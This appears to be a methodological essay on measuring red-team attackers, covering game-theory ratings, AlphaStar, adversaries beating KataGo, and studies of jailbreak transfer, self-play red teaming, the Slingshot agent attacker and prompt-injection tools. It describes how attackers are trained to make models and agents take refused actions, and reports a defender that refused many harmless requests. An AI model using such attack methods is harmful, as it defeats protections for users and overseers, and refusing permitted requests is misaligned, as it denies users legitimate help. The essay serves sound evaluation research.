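The ratings give the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. When Balduzzi and colleagues gave each program two extra numbers to describe the cyclic part, the predictions were right about the favourite in all three.

The name "cyclic part" is a little misleading, because this part can be large even when there is no cycle. In the invented history where the last mover wins, later attackers do at least as well as earlier ones against every defender, so there is no cycle. Ratings still fit this history badly. They predict that the newest attacker will beat the oldest defender 94 per cent of the time and the middle defender 79 per cent, but the true figure for both is 88. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games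 are often like this, with players in a consistent order but gaps between them that aren't additive. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes a system that gives each player two scores, one for skill and one for consistency.

So a poor fit is not enough to show that attackers are cycling. Better evidence would be an attacker that does clearly better than another against one defender and clearly worse against a different defender.

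When results are partly cyclic, ranking attackers by their averages also depends on which opponents are in the test. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that adding copies of an opponent that a player beats will inflate the player's rating. In the invented cycle, all three attackers average 50 per cent. If we add a second copy of defender 1, attacker 3 rises to 59.5 per cent and attacker 2 falls to 40.5, though neither has changed. If strength lay on a single scale, the extra copy would alter the averages but leave the attackers in the same order. A developer that tests a new attacker on a dozen closely related old models could easily misjudge its strength in this way. Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging, which treats the table of results as a game and weights the opponents by that game's Nash equilibrium, so adding copies makes no difference.

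### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind had to deal with cycles when it trained AlphaStar to play StarCraft II, a video game in which two players build armies while seeing only part of the map. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a training system designed to prevent cycling and several ways of checking whether it worked.

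Every agent first learned to imitate human players and then improved by reinforcement learning. Twelve agents of three kinds trained at the same time for 44 days. From time to time, the program added a frozen copy of each to a collection called the league, which grew to almost 900 players.

- The three main agents, one for each of the game's races, were the ones DeepMind wanted to be good. They played 35 per cent of their games against current main agents and 50 per cent against past members of the league. The other 15 per cent went to past main agents they could no longer beat and to past main exploiters.
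- The three main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main agents. Once an exploiter beat all three in more than 70 per cent of games, or ran out of time, the program saved a copy and sent the exploiter back to the imitation stage.
- The six league exploiters looked for strategies that would beat the whole league, and sometimes went back to the imitation stage too.

The exploiters didn't have to be good players. They only had to find weaknesses that the main agents would then have to fix.

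A player that trains against past champions drawn at random wastes most of its games on opponents it already beats. AlphaStar's program favoured difficult opponents instead. It gave each past opponent a weight of (1 − w)^k, where w is the agent's probability of beating that opponent and k is a positive number, and chose opponents in proportion to their weights. If k = 2 and the agent beats three past opponents 100, 90 and 50 per cent of the time, their weights are 0, 0.01 and 0.25, so the agent plays the third in 96 per cent of these games and never plays the first. The agent therefore plays a single difficult opponent often, even in a league of hundreds.

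Vinyals and colleagues compared this rule with simpler ones in a smaller experiment with one map, one race and no exploiters. They measured each agent's Elo rating against a fixed set of test agents. They also recorded its lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents during training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Current agent only | 1,519 | 46% |
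| Past versions, chosen at random | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, favouring difficult ones | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half current agent, half difficult past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play produced a rating almost as high as the best method's, but its agent tended to lose to at least one of its past versions. One bad match-up barely changes a rating based on many opponents. Checking the worst result against all past versions is therefore a much more demanding test than a win over one of them, and it can reveal that an attacker has forgotten something.

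Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding both kinds of exploiter raised it to 1,824. This suggests that practice against narrow specialists can make an agent better against other opponents too.

In the full run, Vinyals and colleagues also tested the main agents against 17 agents from outside the league, each following a strategy the researchers had picked by hand from human play, such as building flying units early. The share of these agents that AlphaStar beat in more than 80 of 160 games rose steadily during training. Unlike a win over an older version, this rise shows progress against strategies from outside the league. The outside agents weren't completely independent, since DeepMind trained them by similar methods and on the same human games.

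Another check used the Nash equilibrium among all the AlphaStar players saved up to a given day, which is the mixture that none of them can beat on average. In rock-paper-scissors, the oldest strategy always keeps a third of the weight, but when players improve steadily, the newest has all of it. AlphaStar's mixture put most of its weight on recent players. One main agent entered the mixture when it was saved on day 20, and newer agents had completely displaced it five days later.

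A new agent that beats one old version may still lose to another old player. The mixture takes all of them into account, so the newest agent couldn't hold all the weight if even one member of the league beat it more often than not. But the mixture covers only players in the league, so a strategy that none of them had found wouldn't affect it.

Across the whole league, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3,000,000 cycles that included at least one exploiter. In each cycle, A beat B, B beat C and C beat A at least 70 per cent of the time. Only about 200 cycles consisted entirely of main agents. Part of the difference arises because nine of the twelve learning agents were exploiters, but cycles were also a smaller share of the trios among main agents. The league's 900 players make about 121 million trios, of which roughly 2.5 per cent were cycles involving exploiters. Even if only 90 of the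 players had been main agents, 200 cycles would be less than 0.2 per cent of the trios among them.

A single scale therefore described the main agents well and the exploiters badly, although both played the same game in the same league. The main agents had to play well against everybody, and they ranked in order of age. Exploiters were trained to beat particular targets, and many of their results formed cycles. GPT-Red trained against a large and varied set of defenders, much as a main agent does. The attackers that Wallace and colleagues trained against a defender that didn't learn were more like exploiters, and they did worse against other defenders.

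DeepMind also entered AlphaStar anonymously on the game's public server, where it ranked above 99.8 per cent of rated human players. Vinyals and colleagues note that the ranking didn't measure how easily someone could learn to exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

### Fewer cycles near the top

AlphaStar's main agents may have fallen on a single scale of strength because strong players generally do. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that most games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents strength, and width represents how much players of that strength beat one another in cycles. The shape is widest in the middle, where players have different styles that beat one another. It narrows towards the upper end because the best players have few exploitable weaknesses in style, and towards the lower end because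 there are few ways of losing to everybody.

If the hypothesis applied to red teaming, wins among very strong attackers and defenders would be more informative than wins among mediocre ones. A new attacker that beat a highly robust model would probably beat most weaker models.

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that enormous cycles exist. In their construction, two players use their opening moves to signal which strategy each is following, then play out a result fixed in advance for that pair of strategies. Go players can exchange about 1,000 bits of information by placing stones on their own halves of the board, so the game contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Nobody trying to win would play like this, so the proof shows how large cycles can be but does not show that good players avoid them.

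The evidence for the narrow tip comes from experiments on small games such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on boards of three or four lines. For each game, the researchers created about 1,000 players, including some that tried to lose, by varying how far ahead a search program looked and what random choices it made. They played every pair against each other, found the Nash equilibrium, and set aside the players in it as the strongest group. They then repeated the process with the remaining players. The largest groups, which had the most cycling, were in the middle of the strength range.

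They also simulated training with a population of fixed size. At each step, they replaced the oldest player with the weakest available one that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but above a certain size, training reached the best strategies in almost every experiment. This is another reason to train an attacker against many different defenders, although how many are needed depends on the game.

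Two studies of human games agree with the hypothesis. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found that cycling in 2020 games on the chess site Lichess was greatest at middling ratings and diminished towards the top. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same pattern in more than 10,000 online games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

Not every game has this shape. In Blotto, two players each divide a fixed number of units among several fields, and whoever places more units in a field wins it. Czarnecki and colleagues found that cycling in Blotto kept increasing with strength, because the best players have to mix more and more arrangements to stay unpredictable. They regard Blotto as a game for theorists rather than one people play for enjoyment. But red teaming resembles it in that a developer has limited training to spread over many kinds of attack, and the attacker looks for whichever kind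 got too little.

The StarCraft evidence is also weaker than it looks. Czarnecki and colleagues included AlphaStar's league among their nine real games, but they acknowledge that the league's shape may reflect how DeepMind built it. The earliest agents lose to everyone partly because every later agent trained to beat them.

The choice of players is a more general weakness. Search programs that differ in search depth and in their random choices are unlikely to include a specialist built to beat one particular champion, and just one such specialist can create a cycle that runs from the top of the scale to near the bottom.

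### The weak player that beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a specialist of this kind to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had become superhuman through self-play. The adversary trained only against frozen copies of KataGo. It couldn't see KataGo's internal weights, but it could query the network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played an early, weak checkpoint, then stronger ones as it began to win, and then versions with more and more time to search ahead.

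The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues added a rule that prevented this, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then trained a second adversary against the repaired program, which led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it all. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until a move before the capture.

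KataGo's search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before a move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits, but the second adversary beat the original KataGo in 97 per cent of 1,000 games at that setting. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games, even though amateurs beat the adversary.

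The results cannot fit on a single scale. If we treat the stronger human and the adversary as attackers, their ranking reverses from one defender to the other.

| | Amateur defends | KataGo defends |
|---|---|---|
| Professional attacks | Wins | Loses |
| Adversary attacks | Loses | Wins |

Wang and colleagues present this as evidence against the idea that Go becomes nearly transitive among strong players. In the simplest version of the spinning-top model, players form layers, and everyone in a higher layer beats everyone in a lower one. The amateur, the adversary and KataGo form a cycle, so they would all have to be in the same layer. Either that version is wrong about full-sized Go, or KataGo is much further from the tip than its results against ordinary opponents suggest. We couldn't have learned either from KataGo's wins over people and other programs.

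An attack that works on a new model can do poorly against an older, weaker one. Wang and colleagues tested adversaries from different stages of training against three checkpoints of KataGo. The attack that worked on the newest checkpoint also worked well on a fairly strong older one, but not on the earliest, a small and much weaker network. This was so even though the adversary had started its training against that network. The attack that had beaten the earliest checkpoint didn't transfer well to the later ones. The researchers conclude that different checkpoints may have weaknesses of their own.

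The ring attack did generalise to other programs. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. An amateur-level player would normally win none. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then used the attack by hand. He won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. The strategy was more general than the adversary's ability to use it, which was reliable only against the program it had trained on.

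### Exploitability

KataGo could be superhuman and vulnerable at once because its ratings measured average results, while an adversary looks for the worst result. Exploitability measures this worst case as how much a player loses, compared with perfect play, to the best possible opponent trained specifically against it. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) gives a version for any number of players, which adds up how much each could gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. The total is zero only at a Nash equilibrium.

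In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock will beat a room full of people who play scissors but lose every game to an opponent who knows the habit. Someone who mixes the three moves equally has an exploitability of zero and will never do better than average.

Researchers can't calculate exploitability exactly for a game as large as Go, because they would need to find the best possible opponent. Any opponent they do find gives a minimum value for exploitability. If the players play each colour equally often, perfect play guarantees a score of at least 50 per cent. KataGo scored about 3 per cent against the adversary at 4,096 visits, so its exploitability was at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50.

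It is harder to show that exploitability is low. AlphaStar's main exploiters did worse as training went on, which suggests the main agents were becoming harder to exploit. But an exploiter with more time or a better search method might have found weaknesses that these missed.

In red teaming, a defender's vulnerability can be measured by the success rate of the best possible attack. A win over an old model is good evidence of that model's vulnerability because it sets a minimum for this rate. It doesn't set a minimum for any other model unless the same attack works on that model or the same attacker can find one that does.

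### Repairs and new adversaries

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began repairing the weakness by starting a small share of practice games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions where a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against repaired versions, and it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) continued the contest with later versions. The adversaries in this table all used some form of the ring attack.

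| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training cost, as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before repairs | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

(The first cost was 14 per cent in the original paper. Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of what KataGo's training had cost.)

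The win rates lie on the diagonal of a cross-time table, so they can't show which side was gaining, but they do show that KataGo remained vulnerable after well over a year of repairs. The repairs also increased the computation that attacks required. The first successful ring adversary took 2,223 days to train on a V100 graphics processor, and the one that beat the May 2024 version took 3,671, including training inherited from earlier adversaries.

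Another adversary found a weakness unrelated to rings. It got the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones where KataGo could not then legally recapture, and won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits. It won less often when KataGo searched further.

Tseng and colleagues also tested whether KataGo's type of neural network caused the weakness. They trained a Go program that used a vision transformer instead, and an adversary using a ring attack beat it 78 per cent of the time at 65,536 visits. This makes the network design an unlikely cause. They suspect self-play, in which a program plays only against itself, so its training games may never expose its weaknesses.

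Their most relevant experiment was an arms race. They trained KataGo to resist the latest adversary, trained the adversary to beat the new KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. Then they played every adversary against every version of KataGo. With enough search, each version of KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries, and each adversary could generally beat the earlier versions of KataGo. The last adversary beat every version, even when KataGo searched a long way ahead.

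Judging by that table, both sides had made historical progress. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the final KataGo. They started from an early checkpoint of the original adversary, from before it had discovered the ring attack, and the new adversary never played the eight versions in between. After 1,401 processor-days of training, about 5 per cent of what was used for the final KataGo, it won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, even though KataGo had spent nine rounds beating past adversaries.

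The arms race had helped, though. The new adversary won only 4 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and further training didn't help. The adversary from the ninth round won 59 per cent at the same number of visits, but it had taken about five times as much training.

The attackers made narrow progress, learning to beat one version of KataGo after another by changing the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it. According to Tseng and colleagues, these differences look subtle to a person and barely affect how hard the attack is to stop. An amateur can defeat any of these attacks by capturing the adversary's small group inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring.

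## What makes a test defender held-out

The last adversary in the KataGo arms race beat every version of the program from nine rounds of repairs. Because these were all versions of one program, the wins were weak evidence of how the adversary would do against other programs. Red-teamers face the same problem when they cite wins over held-out defenders, meaning defenders that played no part in training or selecting the attacker. A defender can meet that definition and still be almost the same as one the attacker trained against.

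### What a test can hold out

Developers also use "held-out" for parts of a test other than the defender.

| Held out | What is new in the test | What a win leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | A model the attacker never trained against | Whether the attacker copes with new tasks |
| Task | A new job or goal, such as calendars instead of email | Whether it can beat unfamiliar models |
| Tool setup | A new harness, or a new way of querying the defender | Whether it can beat unfamiliar models |
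| Attack type | A kind of attack it hasn't practised, such as images instead of text | Whether it copes with new tasks or models |
| Scoring model | A new judge of whether each attack worked | Everything else, if the rest of the test is familiar |

A test can support a claim of generalisation only for what the developer held out. GPT-Red's tests held out scenarios much more carefully than defenders, so they support a broad claim about new scenarios but only a narrow one about new defenders. Success on each separately also doesn't show that an attacker can handle both at once. It may handle a new scenario because it is familiar with the defender, and a new defender because it is familiar with the scenario, but fail when both are new.

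If the same program or model scores attacks in both training and the test, scoring loopholes like those in GPT-Red's direct-injection tasks will inflate results even against unfamiliar defenders.

### Absent from training but still related

A test defender can depend on the attacker's training in at least five ways, even if the attacker never met it.

- Its developer may have used much of the same pretraining text as the developer of a training defender, so both models may have learned the associations that an attack exploits.
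- The two models may have had similar safety training. If they learned to refuse from the same examples, they may also miss the same attacks.
- One may descend from the other. Developers often build a new version by training an old one further.
- The attacker may come from the same family as the test defender, as GPT-Red did when it started from GPT-5.5. It may then find it easier to write text that a relative will follow.
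- The developer may have used results on the test defender to choose the final attacker.

Choosing an attacker checkpoint by its score against the test defender can inflate that score even when the two models are unrelated. Suppose ten checkpoints of an attacker each succeed 30 per cent of the time against the test defender. If the developer gives each one 100 attempts and reports the best result, the reported success rate will average about 37 per cent. The developer can avoid this by choosing the checkpoint on one set of defenders and reporting results on another.

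Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measured how the similarity between two models affects whether attacks transfer between them. They tested 33 jailbreak techniques with 313 harmful requests on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They measured similarity by comparing two models' internal representations of 10,000 harmless prompts and checking how often the models agreed on which prompts were closest to one another.

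For highly similar models, an attack's strength on one always predicted well whether it would work on the other. For dissimilar models this varied, and some still shared many weaknesses. High similarity is therefore a good reason to doubt that a test defender is independent, but low similarity doesn't prove that it is independent.

Angell and colleagues then deliberately made two models more similar by training Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B to imitate how Google's Gemma-2 27B answered 52,000 harmless instructions. Their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, and strong attacks on the Qwen model became more likely to work on the Gemma model too. The same happened with two other pairs. The training included no answers to harmful requests, so imitating ordinary answers can be enough to make two companies' models share weaknesses.

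### Nine relatives or nine strangers

Suppose an attacker can beat half of all model families, and every version within a family has the same weaknesses. Its chance of beating nine versions of one family is 1 in 2, because the first result determines the other eight. Its chance of beating nine models from unrelated families is 1 in 2^9, or 1 in 512. So nine wins within one family favour the hypothesis that an attacker beats every model, rather than half of all families, by only 2 to 1, while nine wins across unrelated families favour it by 512 to 1.

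Real versions differ somewhat, so each adds a little information. If ρ is the correlation between an attacker's results on two versions of the same family, measured across many families, then n versions are worth about as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

unrelated models. With ρ = 0.5, nine versions are worth 1.8 unrelated models, and a hundred are worth just under two. More attempts against each version don't help either. They measure more precisely how the attacker does against this family, which says nothing about the next one.

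Nine versions of one model family are good for studying whether a company's models have become harder to break, but they are a poor sample of the models an attacker might meet. Defenders trained in separate runs from the same language model are also a poor sample.

### What replayed and live attacks test

Running an attacker live against a held-out defender tests the attacker itself, whereas replaying a stored attack tests only that text. If a stored attack works on the held-out defender, that defender shares a weakness with the original target. If it fails, the defender may be robust, or the attack may need different wording. A live attacker can look for that wording, so its failure is better evidence of robustness, provided it is competent and has enough queries.

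An attack called "adaptive" isn't necessarily live, because the word has two meanings. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that machine-learning researchers use it for an attacker who knows about the defence, while security researchers use it for one who refines an attack by trying it repeatedly. An attacker can know about the defence without trying repeatedly, or try repeatedly without knowing about it, and only the repeated tries make an attack live.

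A defender can also stop being held-out during a live test. If the attacker's weights change as it queries the defender, later results show how well it learns to beat that defender, as when researchers trained new adversaries against each repaired version of KataGo. To test skill the attacker already has, the developer needs to freeze its weights and let it learn only from the replies it sees during each case.

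Replays become misleading when developers keep only the attacks that worked on one defender. Suppose that out of 1,000 attacks, 100 always work on model A and never on model B, another 100 always work on B and never on A, and the rest work on neither. Each model falls to 10 per cent of the attacks. If a developer replays only the 100 that worked on A, all of them succeed on A and none on B, so B looks perfectly secure.

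Luck can produce a similar gap even if the models have the same weaknesses. Suppose every attack has a 10 per cent chance of working on either model each time. About a hundred of the thousand will work on A at the first try, and only about ten of those will work on B. But only about ten would work on A a second time, so the developer should rerun the stored attacks on A before comparing the two models.

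When a developer selects attacks that worked on one model, whether old or new, the comparison is biased in favour of the other. If the developer selects attacks that worked on the new model and the old model is still defeated more often, the result is more convincing because the bias favoured the old model.

### One model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained a single model as both attacker and defender. Their system, Self-RedTeam, started from a version of Llama 3.1 8B that no longer tended to refuse. As attacker, the model rewrote a request to make it harder to recognise as harmful, and then as defender it answered the rewritten request. A separate model, WildGuard, judged the result, and training in both roles updated the same weights.

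Liu and colleagues compared this with training only the defender on a fixed set of attacks. The table shows attack success rates for two models, both of which also had some training on ordinary conversation.

| Test set | Starting model | Trained on fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 99.1% | 43.2% | 24.0% |
| WildGuardTest | 47.8% | 25.1% | 13.8% |
| DAN | 93.7% | 45.2% | 39.6% |

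Self-play did better on all three test sets, but the sets aren't equally independent of its training. WildJailbreak's training portion supplied the requests for self-play, and WildGuardTest comes from the same project as the judge. The advantage was smallest on DAN, which has neither connection. We would expect this if part of the gain came from familiarity, though three sets are too few to be sure.

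These results concern the defender. For the attacker, Liu and colleagues mainly measured the variety of its attacks. An attacker trained against a fixed defender kept returning to a few themes whatever the original request, while self-play attacks were 21.8 per cent more diverse in meaning. Variety may well help against unfamiliar models, but showing this would require testing the attacker against some.

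Liu and colleagues also prove that if self-play reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender will give an answer that the judge used in training rates as safe to every possible prompt. This doesn't guarantee safety against all held-out attacks, because the judge may be wrong and training might never reach an equilibrium.

### Separate attackers and defenders

An equilibrium can also be useless. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) proves that one can include a defender that refuses everything. In the paper's version of the game, the defender scores −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a refusal and more than 0 for a safe and helpful answer, and the attacker gets the opposite score.

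1. Suppose the attacker sends only prompts for which every possible answer has an expected score of 0 or less. The defender can't do better than refuse them all.
2. A defender that refuses everything scores 0 on any prompt, so the attacker can't do better by changing its prompts.
3. Neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

The proof depends on the attacker never sending prompts that the defender could gain by answering. To keep the defender from refusing everything, Liu and colleagues made half of their starting requests harmless and penalised it for refusing those. It still came fairly close to that in one experiment, where it couldn't reason privately before answering. Attack success on WildGuardTest fell to 0.6 per cent, but the defender complied with only 47 per cent of harmless requests that were worded to look suspicious, compared with 81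 per cent for the main version. A defender that refuses everything will pass any test made up only of held-out attacks, so the test needs harmless requests as well.

La Malfa and colleagues also argue that sharing weights weakens the attacker. Every update that improves the defender changes the attacker too, and may steer it toward attacks the model already resists. (Liu and colleagues noticed that their attacker sometimes refused to write harmful attacks.) La Malfa and colleagues therefore froze a Qwen2.5 model and trained two small sets of extra weights, one for each role. They compared the resulting attackers with Self-RedTeam attackers of the same size on 100 harmful requests.

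| Defender | Model size | Separate-policy attacker | Self-RedTeam attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other method's defender | 3 billion parameters | 17% | 6% |
| The other method's defender | 7 billion | 18% | 6% |
| Original Qwen2.5 model | 3 billion | 35% | 18% |
| Original Qwen2.5 model | 7 billion | 24% | 9% |

The reported advantage is about 10 percentage points in the cross-play tournament, where each attacker faces the other method's defender, and about 15 points against the original model. Neither attacker had trained against its tournament opponent. But the two attackers faced different defenders, so the gap between 17 and 6 per cent could come from a better attacker, a weaker Self-RedTeam defender, or both.

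Testing against the original model removes this ambiguity, because both attackers face the same defender. But it is a poor test of generality, because the attackers and the defenders they trained against all started as copies of that model. At the beginning of training, each attacker was therefore playing almost exactly the model it faced in the test.

La Malfa and colleagues did hold out the scoring model, using WildGuard for training and GPT-5.4 for the tests. That makes it less likely that the better attackers had merely learned to fool WildGuard. The results are fairly good evidence that the new method produces stronger attackers against Qwen2.5 models. They don't show that separating the weights was the reason, because the two methods also differ in how much of the model they train. They also don't show whether the advantage would carry over to another model family.

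### From one family to several

In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) tested an attacker called Slingshot on several other families. Slingshot is a small Qwen2.5 model with no tools. It talks to a larger AI agent that can use tools such as email or a bank account, and tries to get the agent to take an action it would normally refuse. The software environment checks whether the agent took the action, so success doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

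Slingshot trained by reinforcement learning, without human examples, on 70 tasks against a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent. Training took 156 hours on A100 graphics processors. It learned to send short messages phrased as commands, not the elaborate persuasion Nellessen and Kachman had expected. They then tested it on 41 new tasks, with 100 attempts at each, and repeated the test on other agents. The baseline was the same small model without the training, given either a plain prompt or one with advice on how to attack.

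| Defender | Baseline, plain prompt | Baseline, attack advice | Slingshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B (training partner) | 0.5% | 1.7% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1% | 9.5% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 28.3% | 56.0% |
| Meta-SecAlign 8B | 20.0% | 8.0% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.1% | 0.5% | 19.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.4% | 3.3% | 14.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 0.6% | 11.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not reported | 3.3% | 1.0% |
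| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Training did raise the score from 1.7 to 67.0 per cent, but only the test tasks were new. Nellessen and Kachman made their pool of 575 tasks by varying the names and phrasing in a smaller set, so a test task may closely resemble one from training. They also chose the 41 test tasks because the baseline almost always failed them against this same agent, which kept the baseline's score low.

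Against Gemini, where nobody had selected the tasks to defeat the baseline, the untrained model with a plain prompt already succeeded 40.7 per cent of the time. Training raised this by about 15 points, to 56.0 per cent. This is good evidence that some of what Slingshot learned carried over to another company's model, but quoting only the 56.0 per cent would greatly exaggerate how much.

Slingshot did much better against DeepSeek and Gemini than against two other sizes of Qwen2.5, so a shared family name is at best a rough guide to whether two defenders are dependent. Nellessen and Kachman suspect that the vulnerable models share a "safety genealogy", meaning that their safety training was similar. That would explain the pattern, but they infer it from the results and don't compare the companies' training data.

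Against Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5 Nano and Claude 3 Haiku, the trained attacker did worse than the untrained attacker that was given attack advice. Training had narrowed its approach to one that these models nearly always resisted. A developer who tested only on DeepSeek and Gemini would have concluded that the attacker generalized, while one who tested only on these three would have concluded that it had learned nothing useful.

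The Meta-SecAlign model tested here, built on Llama 3.1 8B, is a smaller relative of the one that Nasr and colleagues broke. It was easier to break than the ordinary Llama model, and Nellessen and Kachman suggest that specialised defences may weaken a model's general safety. But Meta-SecAlign is designed to receive untrusted text through a separate channel, and here the attacker wrote as the user, so the test bypassed its main protection. The baseline also scored 20.0 per cent against Meta-SecAlign, compared with 0.4 per cent against ordinary Llama, so the model seems to have been more compliant in general rather than especially vulnerable to what Slingshot had learned.

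The tests on new agents used a version of Slingshot that writes fresh text for each attempt but sends only one message, so it can't study an unfamiliar defender's replies before attacking. The tests therefore show how widely one style of attack works. An attacker that could query GPT-5 Nano and change its approach might have done better.

### Thousands of copies of one attack

Developers often report how many successful attacks a system has found, but He et al. show why that number can be misleading. They ran two existing attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks for AI agents and kept every prompt injection that worked. Against Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer succeeded at least once on 33 per cent of the tasks and produced 4,282 successful attacks. PISmith succeeded on 69 per cent and produced 7,132.

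The researchers then retrained copies of the model on each collection and attacked them with three methods that neither tool had used, on 40 tasks from a different benchmark. One method replayed prewritten attacks, and the other two searched live for up to about 250 attempts per task. They did the same with Llama 3.1 8B, and retrained each model in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by imitating correct behaviour. The table gives the success rate of the most successful of the three methods, so lower is better for the defender. The last column is for PIPETTE, the researchers' own tool.

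| Model and retraining method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collections produced the weaker defender in three of the four cases, but only one of those differences is large. Each of the 40 tasks is worth 2.5 points, so the two Llama differences come from one task and two tasks. Even the largest difference is 19 broken tasks against 11, as Zorz (2026) notes in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. Zorz adds that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the rates apply to known weak spots.

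He and colleagues think the tools found a few techniques that worked and reused them on task after task. Both tools include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, so an attacker can satisfy them by rephrasing a sentence or adding irrelevant text.

PIPETTE used a language model to describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, and grouped the descriptions into recurring techniques. Another model then rated, from 0 to 1, how well those techniques explained attacks from the prewritten set. The score for RL-Hammer's techniques levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stopped improving early in training. PIPETTE's own tool, which gets an extra reward for successful attacks that known techniques don't explain, reached about 0.60.

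PIPETTE also collected the most attacks, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B, and produced the most robust defender in all four cases, so a large collection isn't harmful in itself. The result fits the idea that variety matters more than quantity, but He and colleagues acknowledge that the tools also differed in how many attacks they collected and how they sampled them.

The formula for related models also applies to related attacks. Suppose that 7,132 attacks use ten techniques equally often. If attacks with the same technique always succeed or fail together on a new model, replaying the collection gives ten independent results. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, it gives the equivalent of about 20. A developer who treated all 7,132 as independent would report a tiny margin of error around a success rate that could be very different for the next technique. It would be better to report the success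 rate for each technique and the number of techniques.

### A test with two unrelated families

A developer could separate most of these explanations with four test defenders. It would train an attacker from a model in family A against other models in that family, then test the attacker on an older and a newer model from each of two other families, B and C. As far as anyone knows, the developers of B and C share no models or safety data with A's developer or with each other. The baseline would be the model the attacker started from.

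The developer chooses the final checkpoint using only family A, then freezes its weights. Both attackers get the same 200 tasks, none of them from training. Each attacker gets 50 live queries to the defender per task, counting every trial. The environment checks whether each attack achieved its goal. The baseline should also get the prompt that works best on family A, because the Gemini results show that attack advice can make an untrained attacker worse.

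Each cell in this table gives invented success rates for the trained attacker and then for the baseline.

| Outcome | B, older | B, newer | C, older | C, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain everywhere | 80%, 50% | 50%, 20% | 80%, 50% | 50%, 20% |
| No gain | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% |
| Gain in one family | 80%, 50% | 50%, 20% | 50%, 50% | 20%, 20% |
| Loss everywhere | 30%, 50% | 5%, 20% | 30%, 50% | 5%, 20% |
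| Gain on older models only | 80%, 50% | 20%, 20% | 80%, 50% | 20%, 20% |

A gain against every defender would be good but not conclusive evidence that training had produced a more general attacker, because an attacker whose training helped against only half of all families would still show it one time in four. Adding a third unrelated family would reduce that chance to one in eight, and would help more than adding several versions of B and C.

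If the attacker showed no gain over the baseline, the explanation would again be that the old defender is weak. The attacker and the baseline would each beat both older models 80 per cent of the time, so training against family A would have added nothing that carried over.

A gain in family B alone would suggest that A and B share something that C lacks. The developer could look for shared training data, or replay stored attacks from family A on B and C. If those attacks worked on B and failed on C, a weakness shared by A and B would probably explain the gain. If they failed on both, the attacker must have found new attacks on B during the test, and its skill at searching would explain more of the gain.

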